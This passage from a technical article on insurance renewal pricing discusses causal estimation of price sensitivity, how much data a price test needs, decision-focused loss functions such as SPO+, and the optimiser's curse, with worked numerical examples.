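The two conditions also conflict. Verschuren, who later extended the method, argues that the first probably holds in car insurance, because insurers calculate price changes from risk factors they have on file. But if they used only those factors, two customers with the same factors would always get the same price change, and researchers would have no similar customers with different price changes to match. Overlap can exist only if something else also affected prices, or if the researchers' model is too rough to reproduce the insurer's formula. Guelman lists regulation, competitive analysis and general business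 objectives among the influences on past prices. A regulator's cap on increases might be related to renewals only through price. Competitive analysis is more worrying, because a rival's cheaper offer can change both the price an insurer sets and the chance that its customer leaves.

### Boosted trees and exact price changes

Verschuren's Dutch data included the premiums of six of the largest competitors, which addresses at least part of this problem. Verschuren dropped the 13% of renewals with the most extreme price changes, because too few customers had received such offers. The remaining changes ranged from −9% to +27%.

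These data were heavily confounded. Customers in the band with the lowest price changes had an average base premium of €607, against €328 in the band with the highest. Comparing the two bands' renewal rates directly would have mixed up the effect of a price increase with the effect of having an expensive policy. After matching, the averages were €490 and €457.

Verschuren estimated the propensity scores with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Guelman and Guillén had used an older form of boosted trees. XGBoost balanced the groups better than random forests or neural networks did, while a smoother, more traditional model did not improve the balance at all. Verschuren also accounted for uncertainty in the filled-in values, which is understated when each value comes from a single match. For each customer, Verschuren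 picked a match at random from the ten closest, repeated this ten times and combined the resulting demand models, so that disagreement between the matches added to the reported uncertainty. This made little difference to the estimated profit.

A more important change was to use the exact price change instead of a band. Verschuren's highest band ran from 12.6% to 27%, and a model based on bands treats all those increases alike. It can recommend only five price changes, one for each band. In the continuous version, a first model estimates how price changes are distributed among customers with given risk factors. The generalised propensity score measures how likely a particular price change was for a particular customer under that distribution. A second model uses this score and the price change to predict whether the customer leaves. To predict whether the customer would leave at another price,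 the analyst enters the new price change and its corresponding score.

The results suggest that customers don't respond smoothly to price changes. Even small changes were followed by a relatively large jump in departures, which Verschuren attributes to people checking the market when they are notified of any change. If so, the smooth logistic curve in most demand models has the wrong shape for price changes near zero, where most insurers would like to operate. The Canadian data contained no such jump.

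Customers were also more likely to leave when their policy was among the cheapest available. Verschuren suggests that people with very competitive policies are the ones who shop around. This is plausible, so the pattern may reflect the kind of customer a cheap policy attracts. An insurer that treated the pattern as causal would conclude that it could keep customers by charging more than its rivals.

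The two versions gave very different profit estimates. With price bands, the insurer could earn up to 20% more without losing more customers. With exact price changes, it could earn about twice as much, while the share of customers leaving fell from 29% to under 20%. Verschuren attributes the difference to the continuous version's finer choice of prices and its use of XGBoost to model demand. But the continuous version was much worse at removing the confounding. After its adjustment, the average base premiums in the lowest and highest bands were still €567 and €359. Some of the extra profit could come from this remaining imbalance, but the study can't show how much.

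### Observed prices against randomised prices

Neither study had a random price test to check its estimates against. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) made that comparison for groceries in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. They worked with a chain in the American Midwest that randomised prices in 82 stores for 35 weeks and did not randomise them in 34 others. The test set 389,890 random prices for 409 products, typically by multiplying a product's last price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2.

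They then estimated elasticity in both sets of stores, before and during the test.

| | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| 34 stores with ordinary prices throughout | 1.63 | 1.97 |
| 82 stores with random prices during the test | 2.05 | 0.34 |

A 1% price increase appeared to reduce sales by about 2% when the chain's managers chose the prices, but reduced them by about a third of 1% when prices were random. The difference appeared as soon as the test began and in all nine product categories. Accounting for temporary promotions reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

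A likely reason is that managers cut prices when they expect demand to be strong or customers to be looking for bargains. In a model, the discount then appears to cause sales that would have happened anyway. Bray and colleagues tried the standard corrections, but none reliably reproduced the experimental result. These included several instrumental variables, which are factors that move the price without affecting demand directly, such as the wholesale cost. The researchers also checked whether customers needed longer to react, and found that responses to ordinary price changes weakened over time, which would make the gap harder to explain.

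The wrong estimates were also more believable. When elasticity is below 1, a shop can increase its profit by raising its price. An elasticity of 2 is therefore consistent with sensible pricing, while 0.34 implies that the shop's prices are too low. Bray and colleagues suspect that a researcher whose correction worked would distrust the result and not publish it.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to insurance. Matching might do better with insurance data, because an insurer records the risk factors behind its prices, whereas a shop can't record everything its managers believed about demand. The direction of the error could also differ, since Bray and colleagues cite similar comparisons in advertising where estimates from ordinary data were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Still, the grocery study is a strong reason not to trust an estimate of price sensitivity merely because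 several methods agree on it and it looks sensible.

### How much data a price test needs

An optimiser makes much of its profit from differences between customers, so it needs more than their average price sensitivity. Miller and Moulder fitted a demand model to randomised prices in their simulated portfolio, assuming every customer had the same sensitivity. The model estimated the average correctly, at −3. Optimising with it raised profit by $0.88m over a uniform price change with the same risk volume, compared with $2.29m when the optimiser used each customer's true sensitivity. In a simulation designed to look more like new business, using only the average added almost no profit.

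Differences in response between groups of customers are much harder to measure than the average response. Suppose Guelman's insurer divides the 20,000 policies in its test into two equal groups, older and younger drivers. Each group has half the data, so the margin of error on its response rises from 0.8 points to 1.2. The difference between the groups combines both errors, so its margin is 1.7 points, twice that of the overall average. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, the insurer needs to estimate it four times as precisely to measure it as clearly as the average. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 16 times as much data. Miller and Moulder take the 16-fold figure from a statistics textbook by Gelman and colleagues.

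An insurer can't solve this problem by ranking customers by their risk of leaving, because the ranking doesn't separate those it could persuade to stay from those who would leave anyway. Guillén and colleagues describe an experiment that tested contact with customers rather than price. It covered about 12,000 Canadian car insurance customers, some of whom received a letter and a courtesy call before renewal. On average, this made no useful difference. Two conventional models identified the tenth of customers most likely to leave, but not those whom the call would influence. A method designed to find differences in response identified a group, about 30% of customers, for whom the call worked well. Contacting customers beyond that group did harm.

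To find out how much randomised data would be enough, Miller and Moulder simulated tests of different sizes, with price changes of up to 5%, 10% or 20% in either direction. They fitted one demand model with a single price sensitivity and another with a separate sensitivity for each of five groups, then measured the profit from optimising with each model. They ran every combination 50 times and averaged the results because single runs varied a lot.

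According to one simulation study, an insurer would need at least 5,000 to 10,000 randomly priced observations to model simple differences between groups of customers. With small samples and small price changes, a model with five customer groups did worse than one that ignored group differences, and sometimes worse than changing everyone's price by the same percentage. Real insurers would probably need more data, because the simulation grouped customers by their true price sensitivity, which no insurer knows.

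Smaller price changes are easier on customers but require more data. Halving the change halves the effect the insurer is trying to detect, while the random variation in who renews stays about the same, so the insurer needs roughly four times as many customers. In the simulation, changes of up to 10% required about 40,000 observations to match the results from 10,000 observations with changes of up to 20%.

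Miller and Moulder think that large insurers could manage this for their main products, but that it may rule out useful optimisation for small insurers and minor lines. Insurers want to randomise prices for only a small part of their business, and they prefer recent data because customers and competitors change. An insurer that randomised prices on 2% of its renewals would need half a million renewals a year to collect 10,000 observations annually.

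## Training a model for the decision instead of for accuracy

Even a well-designed price test leaves an insurer with an imperfect demand model, and some errors cost much more than others. An error costs the insurer money only if it changes the price the insurer charges a customer. Analysts usually ignore this when they fit a model. They choose the parameters that minimise a loss function, which scores each prediction against the true outcome, most commonly by squaring the error.

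Suppose an insurer can charge a customer one of two prices, with an expected profit of £100 at the lower price and £110 at the higher one. One model predicts profits of £90 and £120, and another predicts £110 and £100. Both are wrong by £10 at each price, so each has a total squared error of 200. An insurer using the first model would correctly choose the higher price, while one using the second would choose the lower price and lose £10 in expected profit. That £10 is the decision loss, which is the expected profit at the best price minus the expected profit at the price chosen using the model.

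### A loss function for decisions

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training models on decision loss. The firm still predicts first and optimises afterwards, but it fits the model with the optimisation in mind. Their framework covers decisions whose total cost is a weighted sum of unknown costs, such as a route whose length is the sum of the roads it uses. Write c for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) for the decision that looks cheapest under the predictions. Then

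SPO loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

where the dot means multiplying each cost by its weight in the decision and adding up. The first term is the true cost of the decision the firm makes, and the second is the cost of the best decision. To apply this to prices, treat profits as negative costs.

This loss is hard to minimise. Most training methods use the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, the second model predicts £110 for the lower price. If training reduced that prediction to £109, the insurer would still choose the lower price and still lose £10. The loss stays at £10 until the prediction falls below £100, when it drops to zero. Its slope is zero everywhere except at that drop, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move the parameters. *PolyStepOR* (2026) describes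 the same obstacle for many problems with a limited set of possible decisions.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced the SPO loss with a substitute they called SPO+:

SPO+ loss = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

The maximum is over every decision the firm is allowed to make. SPO+ replaces parts of the SPO loss with larger quantities that are easier to handle, so it is never smaller than the true decision loss. It is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a training method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point.

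For a choice between prices, the formula becomes simpler. For each price, double the predicted profit and subtract the true profit. SPO+ is the largest of these figures minus the figure for the price that is really best. With true profits of £100 and £110, it gives:

| Predicted profits | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90 and £120 | 200 | £0 | £0 |
| £110 and £100 | 200 | £10 | £30 |
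| £106 and £105 | 61 | £10 | £12 |
| £104 and £106 | 32 | £0 | £6 |
| £20 and £200 | 14,500 | £0 | £0 |

SPO+ falls from £30 to £12 to £6 as the predictions move towards the right choice, so training has a slope to follow. It reaches zero once the model predicts that the higher price is better by at least £5, half the true difference. The last row has very large errors, but they don't increase SPO+ because they make the right price look even better.

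The last row also shows that a model trained this way may choose good prices while giving useless forecasts of profit. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example in which straight lines fitted using the SPO loss led to no wrong decisions on the training data but were far from the data points. They suggest combining the SPO loss with squared error to avoid this. An insurer that also needs to forecast its income would probably want a separate model for that.

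### Why a wrong model can still choose well

Ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, would also lead to the best decisions given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ has the same property under some conditions, including that the costs vary symmetrically around their average. The case for decision-based training therefore rests mainly on misspecification, where the model's form can't match the true relationship however much data there is.

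*Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis, 2020) gives an example with two roads whose travel times depend on a single number x between 0 and 1. The first road takes 5x + 1.9 and the second takes (5x + 0.4)², so the second is faster only when x is below 0.28. The model is a decision tree that may split the range of x only once and must predict one travel time per road on each side.

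The tree trained for accuracy splits at 0.62, which reduces the squared error most. The second road is slower on average on both sides of the split, so the tree always recommends the first road. This recommendation is wrong for 28% of the values of x, and following it adds about 8% to total travel time. The tree trained on decision loss splits at 0.28 and always recommends the faster road. If x were a customer's age and the roads were two prices, the tree trained for accuracy would divide customers into two age groups and give both the same price.

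The accuracy-trained tree performs nearly as well as the decision-trained tree when it can make four successive rounds of splits. But each round leaves fewer observations in each group, so an insurer with limited data may not have enough for four rounds.

Elmachtoub and Grigas ran larger simulations. In one, a traveller goes from one corner to the opposite corner of a 5-by-5 grid of points connected by 40 roads. Five known features determine the expected cost of each road. The researchers made this relationship increasingly curved, from a straight line to a polynomial of degree 8, but always fitted straight-line models. They trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 past cases, tested each model on 10,000 new ones, and repeated every setting 50 times.

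When the true relationship was straight or slightly curved, SPO+ and least squares performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead if the costs were noisy. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally became the best method. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves, performed about as well as SPO+ with 5,000 cases but generally poorly with fewer. In a second simulation, where the task was to choose investments from 50 assets subject to a limit on risk, the ranking was similar, but SPO+ had a clear advantage only when the relationship was more strongly curved.

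Insurers' demand models are often misspecified. For example, the usual logistic curve did not match how the Dutch customers in Verschuren's study responded to small price changes. A rating structure with only a few factors resembles the tree with one split, because the insurer deliberately limits how closely its prices can follow the data.

### Choosing from a price list

This framework can handle pricing, even though profit is not a linear function of price, if the insurer chooses from a finite list such as the five price bands used by Guelman and Guillén. The model then predicts the profit at each listed price, so the shape of the demand curve between those prices doesn't matter.

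Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, show how a choice between categories fits the formula. The decision gives each option a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. When the options are prices, the total profit is the weighted sum of the profits at each price, which is highest when all the weight is on the most profitable price.

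A volume target is harder to include because SPO requires the insurer to know which prices are allowed before it makes any predictions. Whether a set of prices meets the target depends on how many customers will renew, which the insurer has to predict. The insurer can instead replace the target with a bonus for each renewal, as in the portfolio calculations described earlier. Uncertainty about renewals then affects only the profits, which SPO can handle, but the insurer still has to choose the right bonus.

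SPO+ can also choose the wrong price when it is trained on individual purchases. Suppose all customers in a group would pay the lower of two prices, for a profit of £100, and 45% would also pay the higher price, for a profit of £250. The higher price is better, with an average profit of £112.50 per customer. Least squares would estimate these averages and choose correctly. If the insurer instead used SPO+ to train a single prediction for the group on each customer's own outcomes, it would choose the lower price, because that price is better for 55% of customers. SPO+ amounts to a majority vote here, giving the £150 gained from one customer no more weight than the £100 lost on another. The guarantee that SPO+ leads to the best decision does not apply, because it assumes that profits vary symmetrically around their average, and they do not when each customer either buys or refuses. Training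 on average profits for groups of similar customers would avoid the error.

### Learning from purchases at one price

Even in that example, the insurer can calculate decision loss only if it knows how each customer would respond to both prices, because it needs the true profit at the best price as well as at the price it charged. A navigation company can record the travel time on every road, including those a driver didn't take, but an insurer sees only whether a customer accepted the one price it quoted.

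In *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data*, Biggs, Gao and Sun (2021) show how to score a pricing rule from such records without first fitting a demand model. They assume that each customer has a maximum price and buys whenever the quote is at or below it. An insurer that knows how likely it was to quote each price can then work out how many customers have each maximum, even though the records don't show any individual's maximum.

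Suppose an insurer tossed a coin to decide whether to quote £400 or £500 to each of 100 similar customers. Of the 50 quoted £400, 40 bought. Of the 50 quoted £500, 25 bought. Since each price had a one-in-two chance, each record stands for two customers. One of the weightings Biggs and colleagues describe counts the records like this:

| Record | Would refuse both prices | Would pay £400 but not £500 | Would pay £500 |
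|---|---|---|---|
| Bought at £400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused £400 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bought at £500 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Refused £500 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Total for all 100 records | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The insurer needs the −2 because some of the people who refused £500 would also have refused £400, and they have to be subtracted from the middle group. A single record gives little information, but the totals are right on average. If each customer's risk cost is £350, charging all 100 customers £400 would earn £50 from each of 80 people, or £4,000. Charging £500 would earn £150 from each of 50, or £7,500. The insurer can use the same method to score a rule that varies prices between customers, then search for the rule with the highest score.

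This weighting makes no use of the 40 people who bought at £400. Many other weightings are also right on average, but they differ in how much their results vary by chance. Biggs and colleagues show that inverse propensity weighting, a standard method for evaluating new rules, is one of these and works best when few customers buy. For when most customers buy, they propose an alternative that starts from the revenue if everyone accepted and subtracts an estimate of the lost sales. In simulations with high sales, pricing rules chosen with this alternative earned 4.37 per customer, against 4.00 with inverse propensity weighting. With low sales, the figures were 0.11 and 0.19. The alternative therefore looks more suitable for renewals, where most customers accept, than for quotes on a comparison website.

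An accurate demand model can reduce the random variation further. If the insurer doubts its demand model, it can use Biggs and colleagues' "locally robust" loss, which limits the variation across a range of plausible demand models.

They tested these methods on 1,151 usable answers to a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. When they trained on 10% of the answers, fitting a demand model and then choosing prices gave an average revenue of 214 kronor per person, while the locally robust loss gave 266. With 30% of the answers, the figures were 260 and 283, so the advantage fell from 24% to 9%. In their simulations, the advantage was under 3% with 50 observations and under 1% with 500. The locally robust loss seems most useful when data are scarce, though the Swedish respondents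 were answering a hypothetical question.

Like matching, the method needs a record of every important confounder and enough overlap, which here means that each customer had some chance of being quoted each price on the list. The insurer must also know that chance. If it quotes a price to only 1% of similar customers, each of those records has to represent 100 people, so the results will vary widely.

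### Which customers to contact

Long before SPO, firms were accounting for decisions in their models, in simpler problems with two possible actions. In cost-sensitive learning, the analyst gives each kind of mistake its own cost. In the earlier example of a hundred renewals, failing to offer a discount to a persuadable customer cost £130, while offering one to a loyal customer cost £20. If every customer is either persuadable or loyal, the insurer should make the offer whenever the chance that a customer is persuadable exceeds 13%, since 13% of £130 roughly equals 87% of £20. A classifier with a 50% threshold would make too few offers.

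If the model's probabilities are accurate, the insurer can use this rule by changing the threshold, without retraining the model. Alternatively, it can count expensive mistakes more heavily during training, which may help if the model is too simple to get all the probabilities right. SPO includes ordinary classification as a special case. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that with two categories and equal costs, the SPO loss is the classification error and SPO+ is the hinge loss, which the support vector machine, an older method, also uses as a substitute for the classification error during training.

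Retaining mobile phone customers was an early application. In *Churn Reduction in the Wireless Industry*, Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues used data on nearly 47,000 US subscribers to predict who would leave, then calculated which subscribers should receive an incentive to stay. The later study *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* also chose how many customers to contact, because a firm that contacts too many can spend more on incentives than it gains. According to Rotterdam School of Management, the study's model compares how much a customer would spend, and for how long, with and without an offer.

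Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, based her case for contacting persuadable customers on field experiments at a wireless provider and a membership organisation. Each firm had randomly chosen which customers received its offer, so she could estimate the lift, the amount by which the offer changed a customer's chance of staying. She then used each dataset to simulate two campaigns, one aimed at the customers with the highest risk of leaving and the other at those with the highest lift. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, an announcement of an award for the paper, reports that targeting by lift reduced departures more in both simulations.

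Contacting the wrong customers can increase churn as well as waste money. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, an earlier paper by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, studied a campaign that recommended different price plans to subscribers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, the researchers found that such campaigns frequently have the opposite of the intended effect.

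SPO changes how the analyst scores the model's errors, whereas Ascarza changed what the model predicts. An insurer that currently ranks customers by their risk of leaving would probably gain more by predicting their response to price with an ordinary loss function than by continuing to predict their risk of leaving with a better loss function.

### What a better claims model is worth

The same gap between accuracy and profit affects the models insurers use to predict claims. Actuaries often compare these models by the Gini index. They sort policies from the highest predicted cost to the lowest, then plot the share of actual claims that comes from the top 10% of policies, the top 20% and so on. A model with no predictive power gives a diagonal line. The Gini index is twice the area between the model's curve and that line, so a model scores higher when it ranks the policies with the most expensive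 claims first.

Semenovich and Dolman (2019), in *Measuring the Value of Risk Cost Models*, worked out when this index also measures economic value. An insurer gains by moving volume from customers who are expensive to keep to those who are cheap to keep. Keeping one more customer through a price cut costs

premium ÷ elasticity − (premium − risk cost)

Ranking customers by predicted claims also ranks them by how expensive they are to keep only if elasticity is exactly 1. In that case, the premiums cancel out and the cost of keeping a customer equals her risk cost. The Gini index then measures the average gain from a certain kind of price adjustment.

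Suppose elasticity is 2. Anna pays £1,000 and has a risk cost of £600, Beth pays £600 and has a risk cost of £400, and Clara pays £800 and has a risk cost of £400. By the formula, one more customer like Anna or Beth reduces profit by £100, while one more like Clara leaves it unchanged. The insurer should cut prices for customers like Clara and raise them for the other two. But a model scores higher on the Gini index for separating Anna from Beth, which brings no gain here, and not for showing whether Clara is underpriced or overpriced relative to Beth.

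Semenovich and Dolman propose a version of the index that ranks customers by marginal profit (the negative of the cost of keeping them), which depends on current premiums and elasticity. They recommend comparing models over a realistic range of elasticities. An analyst could use a separate elasticity for each customer, but they warn that errors in those estimates can strongly affect the result. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test the new index on a real portfolio. The argument still gives an insurer a reason to check whether the claims model with the best Gini index would also improve its prices most.

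### When decision-based training helps

Decision loss ignores any information that doesn't affect the decision. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that this can help a misspecified model by focusing it on the cases where the decision changes. If the model has the right form, however, the ignored information would have helped to estimate it, so training on decision loss learns more slowly.

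The mathematical guarantees are also stronger for least squares. For problems such as choosing from a price list, Liu and Grigas prove an upper limit on the extra decision loss of a model trained with SPO+, which falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data. For least squares, they cite a limit that falls in inverse proportion to the square root. To halve the limit, an insurer would need 16 times as much data with SPO+ but only four times as much with least squares. Both results assume a correctly specified model, and because they are only upper limits, SPO+ may do much better in practice.

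Recent work on pricing gives no clear reason to abandon demand models. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) simulated the pricing of a single product with 2,000 training observations and 25 customer features. A model that learned revenue directly performed about as well as one that learned demand first. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) covers a setting closer to an insurer's, where the firm sees only the result of the decision it made. Its pricing test has 20 products with four possible prices each, but it simulates customers with a logistic purchase model, so it can't show how real customers would respond.

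*Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing* (2025) studies a different approach, in which a firm fits an ordinary model and then adjusts its estimates before choosing a price. This could help with the £1,000 customer, where assuming half her true price sensitivity cost the insurer about twice as much profit as assuming double. An insurer unsure of her sensitivity might therefore do better to assume that she is somewhat more sensitive than its best estimate.

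Liu also suggests collecting more data where the decision is in doubt. In one of his examples, a traveller should switch routes when a feature such as the weather passes a value of about 1. Observations near 1 help locate the switching point, while those above 4 mostly improve the forecast without changing the route. An insurer could concentrate a price test on customers for whom two prices look almost equally profitable, though it would first need a rough idea of who they are.

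### Biased data and the wrong objective

None of these loss functions can correct misleading records. In the earlier example, the insurer gave its 10% increases mostly to settled drivers rather than young ones. Its records showed 81.5% of customers renewing after a 5% increase and 88.5% after a 10% increase, but a fair comparison would have given 87.5% and 82.5%.

Suppose a renewal is worth £600 to the insurer after a 5% increase and £620 after a 10% increase, counting future years. The smaller increase is better, with an expected profit of £525 per customer against about £512. But a model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of driver would estimate from the records that the smaller increase earns £489 and the larger £549. Trained on decision loss, it would choose the larger increase, which would appear to earn £60 more per customer but actually earn about £13 less. A loss function that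 weights records correctly for how likely each driver was to get each price, as Biggs and colleagues' does, would avoid this error, but only if the insurer had recorded the kind of driver.

Decision-based training also optimises whatever objective it is given, even if that objective is the wrong one. For the £1,000 customer, a price of £1,490 maximised one year's profit, but the best constant price was £1,183 if she could keep renewing indefinitely. A model trained on one year's decision loss would get better at finding £1,490, so an insurer that wants long-term profit would set the wrong price more reliably.

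## Why the optimiser finds the model's errors

Even with unbiased records and the right objective, an insurer has only estimates, and its search for the best price tends to end where those estimates are too optimistic. The insurer believed the £1,000 customer's price sensitivity was −3, so it raised her price by 49% and expected a profit of £307. Suppose her true sensitivity is −5.

| Price | Chance of renewing at −3 | Chance of renewing at −5 | Expected profit at −3 | Expected profit at −5 |
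|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,050 (+5%) | 77.5% | 75.7% | £155 | £151 |
| £1,200 (+20%) | 68.7% | 59.5% | £240 | £208 |
| £1,264 (+26%) | 64.4% | 51.7% | £267 | £214 |
| £1,490 (+49%) | 47.9% | 25.7% | £307 | £164 |

The insurer charges £1,490 and earns £164 on average, about half of what it expected. It could have earned £214 by charging £1,264. The old price would have earned £120, so optimising gains the insurer £44 instead of the £187 it forecast.

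An ordinary check of the model would probably have missed the error. At a 5% increase, the two sensitivities give retention rates less than two percentage points apart. If the insurer offered 1,000 customers like her the old price and another 1,000 a 5% increase, it would measure the drop in retention with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, twice that gap. At a 49% increase the gap is 22 points, which the insurer could detect with a few dozen customers, but if it has never raised prices by 49%, it has no such customers in its records.

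If the insurer had instead overestimated her sensitivity, it would have raised her price by less. Across a portfolio, the largest increases therefore go disproportionately to customers whose sensitivity the model underestimates, and the profit forecast is most inflated for those customers.

### The best-looking of many estimates

Even when the estimates are right on average, a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will on average get less than that estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

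Suppose an insurer compares ten pricing rules that would each earn £2m a year. Its estimate of each rule's profit has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100,000. The insurer picks the rule with the highest estimate, which is the one with the highest error because the true profits are equal. The chosen estimate is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

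To find the average overstatement, let F(x) be the chance that a single error is below x. The largest of n errors is below x only if all of them are, and the chance of that is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. It follows that

average largest error = ∫ x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) dx

where f(x) is the bell curve for a single error. Without the factor n · F(x)^(n−1), the formula would give the average of one error, which is zero. With ten options, this factor is about 0.02 for an error of zero and approaches 10 for very large positive errors, so it moves the average towards errors that make an option look good.

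| Equally good options | Average overstatement of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |

The figures up to ten come from Smith and Winkler. The last figure comes from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, which puts the average distance between the largest and smallest of 100 draws at 5.015 standard deviations. The bell curve is symmetric, so the largest is on average half that distance above the centre. The insurer therefore expects about £2.15m from the best-looking of its ten rules, and would expect about £2.25m with 100 rules, but it earns £2m in both cases.

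The curse also applies when some options are better than others. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the option the firm picks with the one that is really best. The picked option has at least as high an estimate, or the firm wouldn't have picked it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate must therefore overstate its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. The best option's overstatement averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best doesn't depend on them. So the picked option's average overstatement can't be negative.

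The overstatement shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but slowly. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the average overstatement is 0.21 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case, which Smith and Winkler corrected to 0.54 in 2007 because of a mistake in their simulation.

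Shared errors also reduce how much the chosen option is overestimated. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker will pick an option with such an estimate. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero.

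### From ten options to 100,000 customers

An insurer's profit estimates for different prices share most of their errors, because they come from the same demand curve. Comparing 1,000 prices instead of ten for one customer therefore adds little to the optimiser's curse. The larger problem is that the insurer chooses a separate price for every customer, using a separate estimate of each customer's price sensitivity.

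Two hypothetical customers resemble the £1,000 customer, but each has a true sensitivity of −4. The model estimates −3 for the first and −5 for the second, so it is right on average. If the insurer charged both £1,348, the best price for a sensitivity of −4, it would expect to earn £291 from the first and £205 from the second. The average is £248, which is also what it would actually earn per customer. If it instead charges each customer the best price under the model's estimate, £1,490 for the first and £1,264 for the second, it expects an average of £260 but earns £236.

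The model is the same in both cases, but its errors cancel only when they don't influence the price. A larger portfolio doesn't help, because the £24 overstatement recurs with every such pair. With 100,000 customers like these, the profit forecast would be about £2.4m too high.

Semenovich and Petterson (2019), in *Unbiased Estimation of Economic Value of Pricing Strategies*, called this effect "fool's gold" and worked out how much of the expected gain an insurer would keep. As Miller and Moulder report the result:

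actual gain ÷ expected gain = b ÷ √(a² + b²)

Here b measures how much the true cost of keeping one more customer varies across the portfolio, and a measures the spread of the errors in the insurer's estimates of that cost. The insurer gets 71% of the gain it expected if the errors vary as much as the true costs, and 45% if they vary twice as much. The formula depends on the true variation because noise makes small differences between customers harder to detect than large ones. Semenovich and Petterson assumed very small price changes and a straight-line relationship between price and demand.

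Miller and Moulder dropped those simplifications and tested noisy estimates in their simulated portfolio of 100,000 customers, where optimising with the true sensitivities had raised profit by 19%. They mixed random noise into each customer's sensitivity while keeping the overall spread of sensitivities the same. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and noisy values, so 1 means perfect knowledge and 0 means pure noise.

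At an accuracy of 0.5, only about 40% of the gain remained. The noisy model still forecast about as large a gain as perfect knowledge would have produced, so the forecast did not show the shortfall.

The insurer might not have seen a clear warning in its accounts either. With a target of $68m in risk volume, profit rose by 17%, close to the 19% available with perfect knowledge, but actual risk volume was only $67m. A flat price increase also trades volume for profit, so Miller and Moulder arrived at the 40% figure by comparing the noisy optimisation with a uniform price change that led to the same actual volume.

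The insurer would have done better not to optimise when accuracy was below about 0.2. Miller and Moulder believe they were the first to find this, and they attribute it mostly to the curvature of the demand model. Suppose two identical customers each have an 80% chance of renewing, and the insurer cuts one price and raises the other for no good reason. The first customer's chance rises to 84.3% and the second's falls to 74.8%, so the average drops to about 79.5%. An insurer with a poor demand model makes many such changes and loses some volume each time, so it needs some real knowledge of its customers just to recover that loss.

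How accurate the sensitivity estimates must be depends on the portfolio. When Miller and Moulder doubled the variation in sensitivity and halved the variation in starting retention, optimisation was worthwhile only at an accuracy above 0.5. When they made the opposite changes, optimisation kept half its gain even when the estimates were pure noise, because it could still raise prices for customers who were very likely to renew. An insurer would struggle to tell which of these portfolios resembles its own, because noise in its sensitivity estimates looks much like true variation.

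Noise also makes it harder to choose between demand models. Miller and Moulder warn that an overfitted model, one that has picked up chance patterns in its data, will typically forecast a larger gain from optimisation but deliver a smaller one. Bolancé and colleagues preferred their constant-elasticity model because it gave the higher expected profit. An insurer that always chooses models this way is subject to the optimiser's curse twice, once in choosing prices and again in choosing the model.

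### Errors that more data does not remove

The errors discussed so far have been noise, which more data reduces. Quadrupling the data would usually halve s, and would also halve the overstatement if the options are equally good.

Misspecification leaves an error that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. A model with the wrong form settles on the best-fitting curve of the wrong shape, and the optimiser will then consistently favour prices at which that curve is too high.

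Miller and Moulder measured the damage from getting the shape of customers' response to price wrong in three ways. In each case the insurer used the usual logistic curve with percentage price changes, while the simulated customers followed a different rule. The test favoured the insurer, because its model ranked all customers correctly by price sensitivity and was right about the average effect of price, so only the shape was wrong.

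The customers first followed a probit curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic but approaches 0% and 100% faster. The insurer set too many prices at the permitted limits but lost only a little of the gain. Under a second rule, a customer's sensitivity depended partly on her starting retention. The total gain again fell only slightly, but many customers' premiums differed by more than 20% from those the correct model would have set. An insurer judging the wrong model by total profit would therefore have little reason to replace it.

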